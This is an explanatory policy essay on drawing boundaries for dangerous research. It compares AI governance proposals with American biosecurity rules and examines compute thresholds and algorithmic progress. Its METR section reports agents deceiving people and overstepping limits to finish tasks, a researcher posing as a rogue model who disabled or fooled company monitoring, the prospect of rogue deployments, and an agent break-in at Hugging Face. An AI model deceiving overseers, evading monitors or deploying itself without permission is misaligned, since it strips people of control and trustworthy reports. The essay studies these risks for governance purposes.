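The AI Futures Project would protect against algorithm leaks mainly by stopping companies from developing the algorithms, which is steering. Its proposal to open the research first depends on limits that would take effect at about the same time.

The plan's broadest limit is on the pace of progress. According to 80,000 Hours, its first principle is to gain time by prohibiting rapid "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems automate AI research and progress accelerates sharply. In the scenario, capabilities rise under control until they match top human experts in the mid-2030s. States then hold them at that level while researchers work on safety, and superintelligence arrives around 2040. The pause could continue indefinitely if safety remained unsolved. States would need to agree on this limit before they had learned much from each other's research.

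The member countries would also try to make most progress come from larger training runs rather than better algorithms, because inspectors can see chips and a government can confiscate or destroy them, but nobody can withdraw an idea. Where companies did improve their methods, governments would push them towards improvements that don't spread easily, such as large collections of training exercises or software designed around particular chips. They would least want discoveries like the cheaper training method, which spreads easily and works for anyone.

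Total transparency works badly for that method. By the time states had seen it, discussed it and perhaps banned it, it would already be in a public database. The ban would bind companies in monitored data centres, but a covert project could keep using the method. When research is dangerous mainly because others can copy it, discussion has to come before disclosure, or at least before public disclosure. Disclosing first works better for other problems. If a company learns from outside critics that a method makes models deceptive, it has good reason to stop using it, and so does everyone else.

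Governments would also have to agree on a schedule of acceptable capabilities, rule on particular algorithms, and judge whether a direction of safety research was promising enough to justify the capabilities it might add. One reader of the plan, who despaired of slowing algorithmic progress this way, imagined a dispute. With the approval of a lenient regulator, an Indian company publishes a paper about a training dataset that made its AI smoother to use. American academics feel that the model has also become smarter, although standard tests don't show it, and complain to their government that the paper is too vague to reproduce. The same officials are also handling complaints about European bias and Brazilian persuasiveness. Everyone involved has plenty of information but no way to decide whether India has broken the agreement.

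Openness could make such disputes better informed, but it would also produce more of them, because more people would be looking at the research. The plan therefore supports a modest version of the transparency position, in which states agree on a rough limit at the start and work out the details as they learn. It doesn't show that states could safely begin with no limit.

Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order in a different way, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, 80,000 Hours reports. He expects that slowing the United States would slow China too, since Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. One measure under discussion would require companies to use at most 20% of their compute for research and the rest for serving customers. This would limit the amount of research but not its subject,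 so inspectors could check compliance without deciding whether any experiment was dangerous. A single government could adopt the measure without an international agreement.

### What METR found

Nobody has tried total research transparency, but some companies have let outsiders examine their most advanced models without a treaty. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how their own staff used them. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

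For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR first assessed what agents could do, using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. One challenge was to hack METR's infrastructure. Agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

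METR investigated whether agents would misbehave by collecting incidents from published reports, private company disclosures and its own tests. It rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how hard it had tried to hide this. Agents facing difficult tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

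METR also tested whether the companies would notice a model misbehaving. One of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for three weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitoring software with modest effort. But the software would have caught him almost immediately if it had been reading his notes. The same tricks would be very difficult for current models, because they have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems.

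METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept a deployment running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

This was monitoring for warning, and it produced a definite finding without any agreement on which research is permitted. The finding didn't legally require any company to change anything. Two months later, agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The break-in fits the broader point in METR's report that agents will overstep their limits to complete a task. But it happened during a safety exercise, so it doesn't directly confirm the report's forecast about agents that companies use in their daily work.

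### The questions METR could not ask

*Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes how METR got its information from the companies. Its author works for METR and ran the process behind the report. The author is probably Ajeya Cotra, who the interviewer Robert Wiblin says led the work with Hjalmar Wijk.

METR's researchers had to decide how to structure their argument about risk before they wrote their questions. Each question needed an obvious connection to the danger that a model might pursue aims its developers don't want. They asked whether models reasoned in "neuralese", which people can't read, and all four companies said theirs did not. But they could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, although the answer might have raised concerns that nobody at METR had thought of. A friend of the author compared this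 to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

The companies' contacts passed the questionnaire to their superiors, and lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. Companies could also redact information as they saw fit. For months, only a very small group at METR could discuss everything that went into the report. The researcher inside Anthropic could not tell his manager how the exercise was going. Once the redactions were finished and METR could talk to more people, "a whole host of new considerations" came up.

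METR was in effect working with a scope rule based on danger, under which the companies would disclose what was clearly relevant to a known risk. Such a rule requires the monitor to know what is dangerous before looking, which defeats the purpose if the monitor is there to learn. This problem is a better argument for broad disclosure than any general appeal to openness, because it would remain even if every company answered honestly.

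The essay is limited evidence because it comes from a single auditor, dealing with four American companies that took part voluntarily. Inspectors with treaty rights could demand more access, while inspectors from a rival country might get much less. The author, whose job is to obtain better access, naturally notices where it fell short. Nobody can say whether the narrower questions caused METR to miss any dangers. The essay still shows that a monitor's questions can become too narrow even when the companies cooperate and no treaty defines a breach.

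Redaction may be less of a problem than limits on what auditors can ask. An auditor who has read the full text can judge whether a company was right to remove a passage, but nobody can judge an answer that the auditor was not allowed to ask for. METR (2025) reviewed an earlier risk report by Anthropic and found that its redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately.

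The essay also makes the bolder claim that total transparency would make rules much easier to enforce. Several AI companies have said they don't intend to put "too much training pressure" on their models' written reasoning, since this could teach a model to write whatever looks harmless. If every training run were public, researchers at rival companies could object as soon as someone violated the spirit of that promise, and regulators would not have to define every edge case in advance.

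This is plausible when most experts would agree that a company had gone too far, but less so in borderline cases. Seeing every detail of a training run does not reveal how much pressure is too much, and a rival has a commercial reason to call almost any amount excessive. Two governments could look at the same logs and reach opposite conclusions, as in the invented case with 500 disputed projects.

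The author does not expect companies to accept total transparency, since it would destroy very valuable trade secrets and eliminate much of the United States' lead over China. A more limited system built on outside auditors seems more likely. The author is especially hopeful about placing evaluators inside companies, where they might notice things that no questionnaire covers.

### A discovery that needs few chips

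Greater access would not help if the most dangerous research were already public. A reader made this objection to Plan A in an online reply to *AI 2040*. The reader argued that the plan mostly regulates what companies do in giant data centres but requires the ideas themselves to be open, so researchers might discover and publish an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman AI. The reader quoted Steve Byrnes, who thinks such AI will come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results. Byrnes expects that once they find the new approach, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch.

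The reader would rather restrict what researchers may publish or teach, as governments already do with nuclear weapons. American and Chinese officials would always be present in each other's laboratories, but the public would lose its view of advanced work, which only people with security clearances could see. The reader also doubted that openness slows anyone down. Google published the design of the transformer, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic built their success on it.

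Others thought this overstated the plan's weakness. One pointed to the measures meant to slow algorithmic progress. Another estimated that roughly 90% of such progress depends on large amounts of compute, which would leave small teams little chance of finding the breakthrough. That figure is relevant, but it is an average over past discoveries, and the objection concerns a single exceptional one.

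Secrecy might not save the deal if both governments knew the efficient algorithm, because each could run it without the other's knowledge. The objector accepted that this would be very bad, and put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95% even if Washington and Beijing kept the algorithm to themselves. Restricting publication would help before that point, by delaying the algorithm's discovery.

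One of the plan's authors replied that restrictions on researchers' speech would probably make the public worse at judging AI risks and safety cases, and would also bring the usual harms of censorship. The author was still open to a stricter plan if governments were willing to adopt it and someone found a way to reduce these harms.

The plan's supporters and the objector disagree less about the value of openness than about whether there is anything left to learn. The supporters believe that some research directions are much safer than others and that critics can help to identify them. The objector thinks that nearly any further progress by the leading companies will end in disaster, and puts the probability at 98%. Someone who believes that doesn't need a careful boundary between safe and dangerous projects, because almost all projects would count as dangerous, and the main reason to inform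 the public is to persuade it to demand a halt. Monitoring research in order to learn from it makes sense only if the findings could still change what governments do.

### Knowledge before rules

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make a different case for learning first. They want governments to avoid overregulating AI in the short term and to spend heavily on becoming able to regulate it well. They base this on the assumptions that AI as important as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to manage it. They also assume that governments will have to oversee it in some way because of its military uses, and that building competent institutions takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will start too late.

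Winter and Bullock are sceptical of early rules because governments predict technology badly and find rules hard to change. In 1992 the United States passed a law on home audio taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. A list of banned training methods could go out of date just as quickly, and companies might still have to obey it. But they think almost any spending on expertise and information is worthwhile. They argue that even a 5% chance of improving so large a transition would justify a measure's cost.

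Winter and Bullock therefore support building the government's knowledge before writing detailed rules, but only domestically and in a fairly mild form. The transparency laws they mention, in California and New York, require frontier AI developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk. They want measures that place negligible burdens on companies, and having to publish nearly all of its algorithms would be a substantial burden on a company. They also oppose an international treaty against frontier AI development and think it has no realistic chance in the near future.

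Their approach works if the warning signs come early enough for governments to use what they have built. They accept that preparation might stop being enough and that substantive regulation could become necessary if serious dangers were appearing, but they don't want to commit to regulation now. Scher and colleagues fear that by the time such dangers appear, chips will have spread too widely for limits to work, which would leave a government that waited with fewer options.

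Another reader of Plan A noticed that total research transparency has a similar problem. Governments can amend a rule when they learn more, but they can't withdraw an algorithm once it has been published. Confidential reports to governments on large training runs and the resulting models' capabilities would keep more options open, although outside critics would have much less information.

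## Drawing the boundary in biology

Biologists have argued for fifty years about which experiments are too dangerous to do. Their rules are the best available evidence on whether anyone can write a research boundary that competent people will apply the same way. They are weak evidence about inspections between rival states, because they are mostly national and usually bind only researchers who take government money.

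### Agents, results and purposes

A rule can sort experiments by the organism they use, by their expected result or by their purpose. Sorting by organism is the easiest. The rule lists dangerous agents (pathogens and toxins), and a reviewer only has to check whether a project uses one, so two reviewers will nearly always agree. But the list also covers harmless work, such as testing a vaccine against a listed virus, and misses dangerous work on anything its drafters left out.

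Sorting experiments by result follows the danger more closely. The rule covers specified outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, in any organism. But a reviewer has to predict the result before anybody has done the experiment. Experiments that give an organism a new or stronger trait are called *gain-of-function* research, and most of them are harmless. *Gain-of-Function Research*, a 2016 ethical analysis, defines the controversial ones as those intended or expected to make pathogens more transmissible or virulent, and adds that those that actually do so should perhaps count too.

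These tests can disagree. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, the US government's audit office, mentions experiments from 2001 that produced a vaccine-resistant strain of mousepox. The researchers were looking for a way to control mice as pests and did not expect this result, so a reviewer who read their proposal would have had no reason to stop them. A list of human pathogens would also have missed the experiments, because mousepox does not infect people.

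The general-purpose criterion in the Biological Weapons Convention permits or prohibits work with biological agents according to its purpose. Nearly everyone who studies dangerous pathogens wants to prevent disease, so the criterion permits experiments that could cause harm through an accident or through someone else's misuse of the findings. Defensive research can also be mistaken for a violation, because a laboratory studying how an attacker might use a pathogen looks a lot like one planning an attack.

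### Asilomar and the Fink report

In July 1974, American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February to decide how to resume. They matched precautions to estimated risk, so more hazardous experiments needed better-contained laboratories. They recommended postponing only a few kinds of experiment, including some with highly dangerous pathogens. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines in 1976. It relaxed the guidelines over the next few years, as experience suggested most of the work was safer than people had feared.

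The scientists at Asilomar needed less foresight to draw their boundary than they would have needed for a ban. If they overestimated a risk, a laboratory had to spend more on containment but could still do the research. They also had an easier problem than arms negotiators, because the organisers left biological weapons off the agenda and few of the participants had money at stake yet.

The *Fink report*, published in 2004 by a National Research Council committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink, dealt mainly with misuse. The committee defined seven "experiments of concern" by their results, which would show how to defeat a vaccine, make a pathogen resistant to treatment, make it more virulent, make it more transmissible, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or make an agent easier to use as a weapon. The committee wanted experts to discuss such experiments before anyone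 carried them out or published them, but it did not propose banning them.

Several other bodies then called for similar reviews. British research funders introduced them in 2005, and the United States had already created a National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. But *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that hardly anyone publicly explained how reviewers could weigh harms against benefits, or how they were doing so. Reviewers could use the committee's seven results to identify projects to discuss, but not to decide what to do about them.

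### The bird flu papers

In 2011 the American government asked the board whether *Science* and *Nature* should publish papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus occasionally infects people, sometimes fatally, but does not pass easily between them. *Biosecurity and Dual-Use Research* (Vogel, Ozin and Suk, 2015) reports that in September of that year scientists announced a modified version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as a stand-in for humans. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had submitted the papers, and the American government had helped to fund both.

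In December 2011, the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. In January, flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments. In February, a World Health Organization meeting of mostly flu specialists and health officials favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. The board met again at the end of March, read revised versions of the papers and backed full publication of both, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared by the end of June, although Fouchier first needed an export licence from the Dutch government.

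The revised papers seemed less useful to an attacker than the board had thought, and new information suggested that the findings could help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Nobody had found a workable way to share the missing details only with people who needed them.

A rule based on agents would have flagged both projects, because H5N1 was already regulated, but it would also have flagged laboratories that only tracked H5N1 in poultry. A rule based on expected results would have clearly picked them out, since both teams were trying to make the virus spread between mammals. A rule based on purpose would have cleared both projects, because both teams wanted to prepare for a pandemic.

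None of these rules would have settled the argument on the board, because its members agreed on what the virus was, what the teams had done and why. They disagreed about how much harm and how much good publication could do. People can therefore classify an experiment the same way and still reach opposite decisions about it. The board's choice was also harder because the research was finished before the board saw it, so members could restrict only the description.

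### Combining agents with results

On 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting, the US government issued a policy that combined two of the tests. *Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification* describes how this policy and a companion policy from 2014 worked. A federally supported project needed review if it used one of fifteen listed agents and its researchers could reasonably expect one of seven results.

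Requiring both conditions reduces false alarms. A vaccine test on a listed virus is not flagged unless it is likely to produce a listed result. But the rule also misses a dangerous project if it avoids either list, and the fifteen listed agents included no coronaviruses. When the government paused funding for some gain-of-function research in October 2014, it used a different list, which covered influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause applied to studies that would make these viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air between mammals, according to the NIH statement in CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*. The government also asked privately funded researchers to stop voluntarily, according to Newsday's *White House halts funding for flu virus experiments*.

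A framework from the Department of Health and Human Services replaced the pause in December 2017. It required department-level review before officials could fund any proposal likely to create an enhanced version of a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. GAO reports that NIH had referred only four projects by July 2025. Three went ahead after researchers changed them or removed parts, and the fourth received no money. Over much of the same period, NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that used the agents on the older list. That list covered different pathogens, so the numbers are not directly comparable. The four referrals could mean that very little research meets the framework's criterion, or that officials rarely decide that it does.

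In May 2024, the government published a policy to replace the earlier ones, with longer lists of agents and results. Universities prepared to follow it from 6 May 2025. On 5 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the White House issued an executive order telling officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days.

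### The rule without a list of agents

The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) drops the list of agents and defines dangerous gain-of-function research by seven results, most of them close to those in the Fink report. Research counts if it seeks or achieves one of these results and "could result in significant societal consequences". The order suspended federal funding for such research until a new policy was ready. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, the biosecurity organisation NTI welcomed parts of the order but warned that it also threatened research needed to prepare for pandemics.

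Officials missed the deadline, as Reason (2025) pointed out that September. The White House approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) divides the research into two classes, rather like the controlled and banned research in MIRI's draft treaty:

- Dangerous research seeks or achieves one of the seven results, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one, and could do significant harm to society. It can get no federal money.
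- Potentially dangerous research could lead to one of the results and to similar harm. It can get federal money if a new independent body finds that it does not belong in the first class.

The policy covers federally funded research, but universities that take federal money must also report dangerous projects funded by others. Researchers must classify their own proposals. If a project turns out to be dangerous after it has begun, they must stop and notify their funder within 24 hours, which would deal with surprises like the mousepox result. The independent body may check up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not dangerous. Anyone who fails to recognise and report dangerous research can lose federal funding for up to five years.

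Such penalties make clear definitions important. The health department's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), says the policy will replace several complex and subjective standards with "a single, clear standard". But the policy gives no figure for a substantial risk. It says that research has the potential for a result if experts would expect that result with "a non-trivial likelihood", and it excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. Suppose three specialists put the chance that a project will make a virus more transmissible at 2%, 10% and 30%. All three could apply the policy correctly, yet the first could call the result highly unlikely and clear the project, the second could send it for review, and the third could consider it prohibited.

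According to a footnote, reviewers should also weigh possible benefits for vaccines and treatments against the possible harm. GAO asked eight experts whether gain-of-function research of concern had helped to develop vaccines or treatments for specific viruses, and they split evenly. If reviewers are as divided as these experts, they could agree about a project's risks and still classify it differently.

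Some critics of gain-of-function research consider this flexibility a strength. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson argues that no set of lists could cover everything biologists will come up with. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), he reads the policy as prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's categories are broad and that shutting the research down would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Infectious disease specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) had similar concerns.

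The table shows how the bird flu experiments would have fared under each American rule.

| Rule | How it draws the line | What happens to the bird flu experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 policy | Fifteen agents combined with seven results | The funder reviews them and may set conditions. |
| 2014 pause | Three groups of viruses combined with expected harm or spread | They get no new federal money. |
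| 2017 framework | Enhanced versions of likely pandemic pathogens | The health department reviews them before funding. |
| 2026 policy | Seven results in any organism | They get no federal money, as Wain-Hobson reads it. |

*Science* reported in 2019 that the health department had approved new bird flu projects by both teams under the 2017 framework. Within twelve years, one government paused this kind of research, allowed it and then prohibited it. New evidence explains some of these changes, but the government also changed how much risk it would accept. Two governments would have to make such changes together or end up with different rules.

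The 2026 policy also bans federal funding for any life sciences research in "countries of concern", such as China, the example given in the 2025 order. American officials can therefore allow a project in Wisconsin and refuse to fund the same project in Wuhan. That may be sensible if they trust only one of the laboratories, but rival states could hardly use a rule based on location as a shared research boundary.

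### When reviewers disagree

The 2025 order soon led to a dispute over classification. In June, NIH's *NOT-OD-25-127* (2025) gave grant holders until the end of the month to check their own projects against the definition, while NIH reviewed its grants. NIH suspended more than 40 awards and flagged another 172 for possible suspension, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis, HIV and hepatitis C.

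At least 22 of the suspended awards were for tuberculosis research. NIH placed twelve of these in the category of making a pathogen resistant to treatment or harder to detect. Treatment Action Group replied that most of the suspended studies looked for genes that already let tuberculosis resist drugs or evade the immune system, and that some were meant to weaken the bacterium. The group cites a *Washington Post* report that Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, had overruled NIH experts and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that they considered safe.

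NIH gave a different account, which OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces. NIH leaders had asked staff at the infectious disease institute for every project that could meet the definition. The staff made the list but then removed the projects they judged not to be dangerous. Memoli told them to submit the full list, and NIH said it would make final decisions under the coming policy.

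If that account is right, the two sides were partly answering different questions. Memoli wanted to know which projects might be dangerous, and the staff reported which ones they thought were dangerous. This makes the episode weaker evidence that experts disagree. But it shows how much a rule's wording can matter, because a few words decided whether tuberculosis laboratories kept their funding. ASM, the microbiologists' society, complained that NIH had suspended projects long recognised as essential to public health and already subject to close review.

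There are other signs that the classification is uncertain. In 2016, during the earlier pause, NIH grant managers flagged a project on bat coronaviruses involving a laboratory in Wuhan as possible gain-of-function research. They and a review committee then decided that the pause did not apply, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of the research. GAO's definition of gain-of-function research of concern covered experiments on self-spreading vaccines to protect wild animals from Ebola, even though the experiments did not make Ebola more likely to reach people. In 2023, GAO recommended that the health department adopt standard terms for deciding which proposals to refer, but the department had not done so by December 2025.

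These cases show that disagreement happens but not how often. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* argues that data on reviewers' judgements are critical for improving such assessments. But an overall agreement rate calculated from such data can be misleading. Suppose two reviewers each read the same 1,000 projects and flag ten as dangerous, but only five projects are on both lists. They agree about 990 projects, or 99%. Yet they agree about only a third of the 15 projects that either of them flagged, which are the ones governments would argue about.

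Dangerous projects seem to be rare. *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* (Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2023 workshop where scientists with opposing views agreed that gain-of-function research of concern was a very small fraction of biology. In *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) found nearly 20,100 papers with "gain of function" in the title or abstract. After several rounds of sorting by software and people, 145 of them, or about 0.7%, appeared dangerous. When real cases are this rare, most of the projects a reviewer flags could easily be false alarms, as with the hypothetical detector of forbidden AI projects. The phrase "gain of function" is also a poor guide to danger, since most research that uses it does not involve infectious microbes and some worrying studies never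 use it.

### A line drawn in advance

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about *mirror bacteria*, which nobody can make yet. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. The scientists feared that immune systems would largely fail to recognise it and that few natural predators could eat it, so it might spread unchecked through people, animals and plants. They thought that making one was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, and that funders refuse to pay for work towards them, unless strong evidence showed that they would be safe.

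This boundary was easier to state than the rules for gain-of-function research. It depends on how the organism is built, so a reviewer doesn't have to judge the researchers' intentions or whether a virus has become substantially more transmissible. Stopping also disrupted little, because no patients, companies or surveillance programmes relied on mirror bacteria. Some of the scientists who signed had been working towards them. The usual defence of the bird flu experiments, that nature might produce the same virus anyway, hardly applies to an organism so unlike anything in nature. Most of the expected medical benefits would come from individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs, and the scientists wanted that research to continue.

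The American government adopted a version of this line in its 2026 policy. A footnote counts the creation of mirror organisms as "enhancing the harmful consequences" of a biological agent. That category is an odd fit, since someone who built a mirror bacterium from scratch would not be enhancing an existing pathogen. The drafters probably had to name mirror organisms because the policy's seven results did not obviously include them. The policy also generally exempts research done only on computers, so a federally funded team could still design a mirror organism as long as it did not try to make one. The White House is to convene officials to follow developments involving both biology and AI, including this kind of research.

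Scientists disagree more about the steps that lead to a mirror organism. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in China who works on mirror molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that complete mirror organisms were still a distant prospect and that fear of them should not hold back research on the molecules. At meetings in Paris and Manchester that year, scientists discussed where such research should stop. If the ban covers only the finished bacterium, a team could lawfully do nearly all the work of making one. A ban on mirror versions of ribosomes, the cell's machines for building proteins, would stop teams further from a finished organism, but it would also rule out a promising way to make mirror drugs.

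A ban on superintelligence has the same problem. Governments may find it fairly easy to agree that nobody should build one. They may find it harder to agree about a training method that halves the computation a model needs because, like the mirror ribosome, it brings the banned technology closer but people also want it for other reasons.

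## Drawing the boundary in computer science

Biosafety reviewers can check whether a virus is on a list, but AI research has no organisms to list. People who want to limit AI research have instead proposed sorting projects by the computation they use, the capability they reach, the method they study, their stated purpose, or the conditions in which people work. Studies of AI progress since 2012 give some idea of how well these rules would work.

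### Computation

A compute limit is the easiest of these rules to apply, because an inspector only has to compare the compute used with the limit. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and ban those above 10^24. But such limits slow research only if it needs a lot of compute.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines the computing power used to develop 36 innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers had described their training in detail. All 36 concern pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. For each innovation, Barnett found the paper that introduced it, added up the operations used to train every model in that paper, and worked out how fast the researchers' hardware was.

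Many of the innovations took little computing power to develop. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP for all its experiments, or 1/250 of the amount that would need approval under the draft treaty. The experiments ran on one machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. Barnett estimates that researchers could still have developed about half of the 36 innovations if nobody had been allowed more computing power than eight H100s, and also about half if total operations had been capped at the amount used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019.

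Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so a brief trial is enough to show they work. But some need many chips at once. The ZeRO paper, which introduced a way of spreading training across many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s. A cap on hardware would have stopped that work, but a cap on operations would not have.

These findings weaken the case for a compute rule because researchers who are forbidden to train large models can still look for ways to improve small ones. But Barnett counted only the published experiments behind successful ideas, leaving out failures, later tests at larger scale, and unpublished work at companies such as OpenAI and Google. The compute used in such papers has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding papers that used almost none. If that continues, the median innovation of 2028 will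 take 10^24 FLOP to develop, which is the draft treaty's upper limit. However, researchers short of compute would probably learn to manage with less.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, partly restore the case for a compute rule. They trained small language models of different designs and measured how much computation each needed to reach the same accuracy. The LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time, needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a lower level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage.

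A second change also paid off more at larger scale. Developers had been making their models too big for the amount of text they trained them on, and correcting this saved a factor of 3.7 at the same scale. The other changes that the team examined, taken together, saved only a factor of 2.6. The total is

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400.

The first two factors account for 88% of this on a logarithmic scale, the natural scale for dividing up gains that multiply. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold total gain between 2012 and 2023, which leaves about a 6.5-fold gain unexplained.

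If the most valuable ideas help mainly in large training runs, a cap on compute removes much of their benefit. It also makes them harder to recognise, since they may look unremarkable in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

But "large" is relative, since sixteen H100s, the biggest cluster the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, could perform 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in about ten days. The transformer's inventors also didn't need a big cluster to notice its advantage, because by one estimate it was already 20 to 50 times more efficient than the LSTM at around 10^19 FLOP. The figure of 352 is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the experiments behind it stop below 10^18 FLOP, or 10^17 for the LSTMs, and calls it heroic to extend their results by five orders of magnitude.

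### How a fixed threshold erodes

If better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor g every year, then after t years a run of C operations can do what C × g^t operations do today. With the factor of three that the treaty's drafters assume, a run at their lower threshold catches up with today's upper one in a little over four years. In general, it does so when

g^t = 100, or t = ln 100 ÷ ln g.

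The result depends heavily on g, and estimates of g vary. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the computation needed halved every 8.4 months (with an uncertainty range of 4.5 to 14.3 months), a factor of about 2.7 a year. For models released between 2023 and 2025, the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a factor of 16 to 60, counting improvements made after pretraining. Epoch AI's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, though its author says the guess might be different on another day.

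| Yearly factor | Where it comes from | What a 10^24 FLOP run can do after two years, in today's FLOP | Time until 10^22 FLOP does what 10^24 does today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 4 × 10^24 | 6.6 years |
| 2.7 | Halving every 8.4 months | 7 × 10^24 | 4.7 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 10^26 | 2 years |
| 60 | High end of MIRI's range | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 years |

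If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 10 a year, states would have to cut the upper threshold from 10^24 to 10^20 FLOP over four years to hold capability constant. By then, a single H100 could complete a prohibited training run in little more than a day.

A threshold might erode more slowly than the table suggests. Some of the measured progress comes from *distillation*, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the computation. Distillation helps small models catch up with the best existing model, but if states stopped anyone from training a better one, there would be nothing more advanced to imitate. Gundlach and colleagues also think very small models have improved much more slowly, perhaps only 20-fold in a decade at 10^16 FLOP.

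Their work also reveals a problem for negotiators. In a *mixture of experts* model, only part of the network works on each piece of text. In a hypothetical series of ever larger models of this kind, efficiency improves by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at a constant factor of two relative to an ordinary transformer. Two governments that had agreed to lower a threshold in line with algorithmic progress could therefore propose very different cuts, even if both calculated correctly.

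### Capability

A rule based on capability would not have to be lowered constantly. Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a much newer model that took about as much computation to train but does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A capability rule could treat the two models differently, which a compute rule would not.

Someone would have to measure capability, though, and developers can train a model to do well on a known test. Even researchers with no stake in the result get imprecise answers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates how fast models improve on a fixed training budget. Its estimates range from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its own capability scale.

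Like a red line, such a rule applies only once the model exists, and Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that by then it may be too late. The trained weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy. Even if a state deleted a forbidden model it had trained by accident, it would have no way to prove to others that no copies remained. A model that took 10,000 chips to train may run on just a few. Barnett therefore prefers to prevent the training, which requires predicting a model's capability from evidence such as the compute or method used to train it.

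### Method

The draft treaty's rule on methods would restrict research that "dramatically" reduces the computation needed to train general-purpose AI. The rule could leave most research unrestricted, because most of the individual changes that Gundlach and colleagues measured reduced computation by less than a factor of 1.5.

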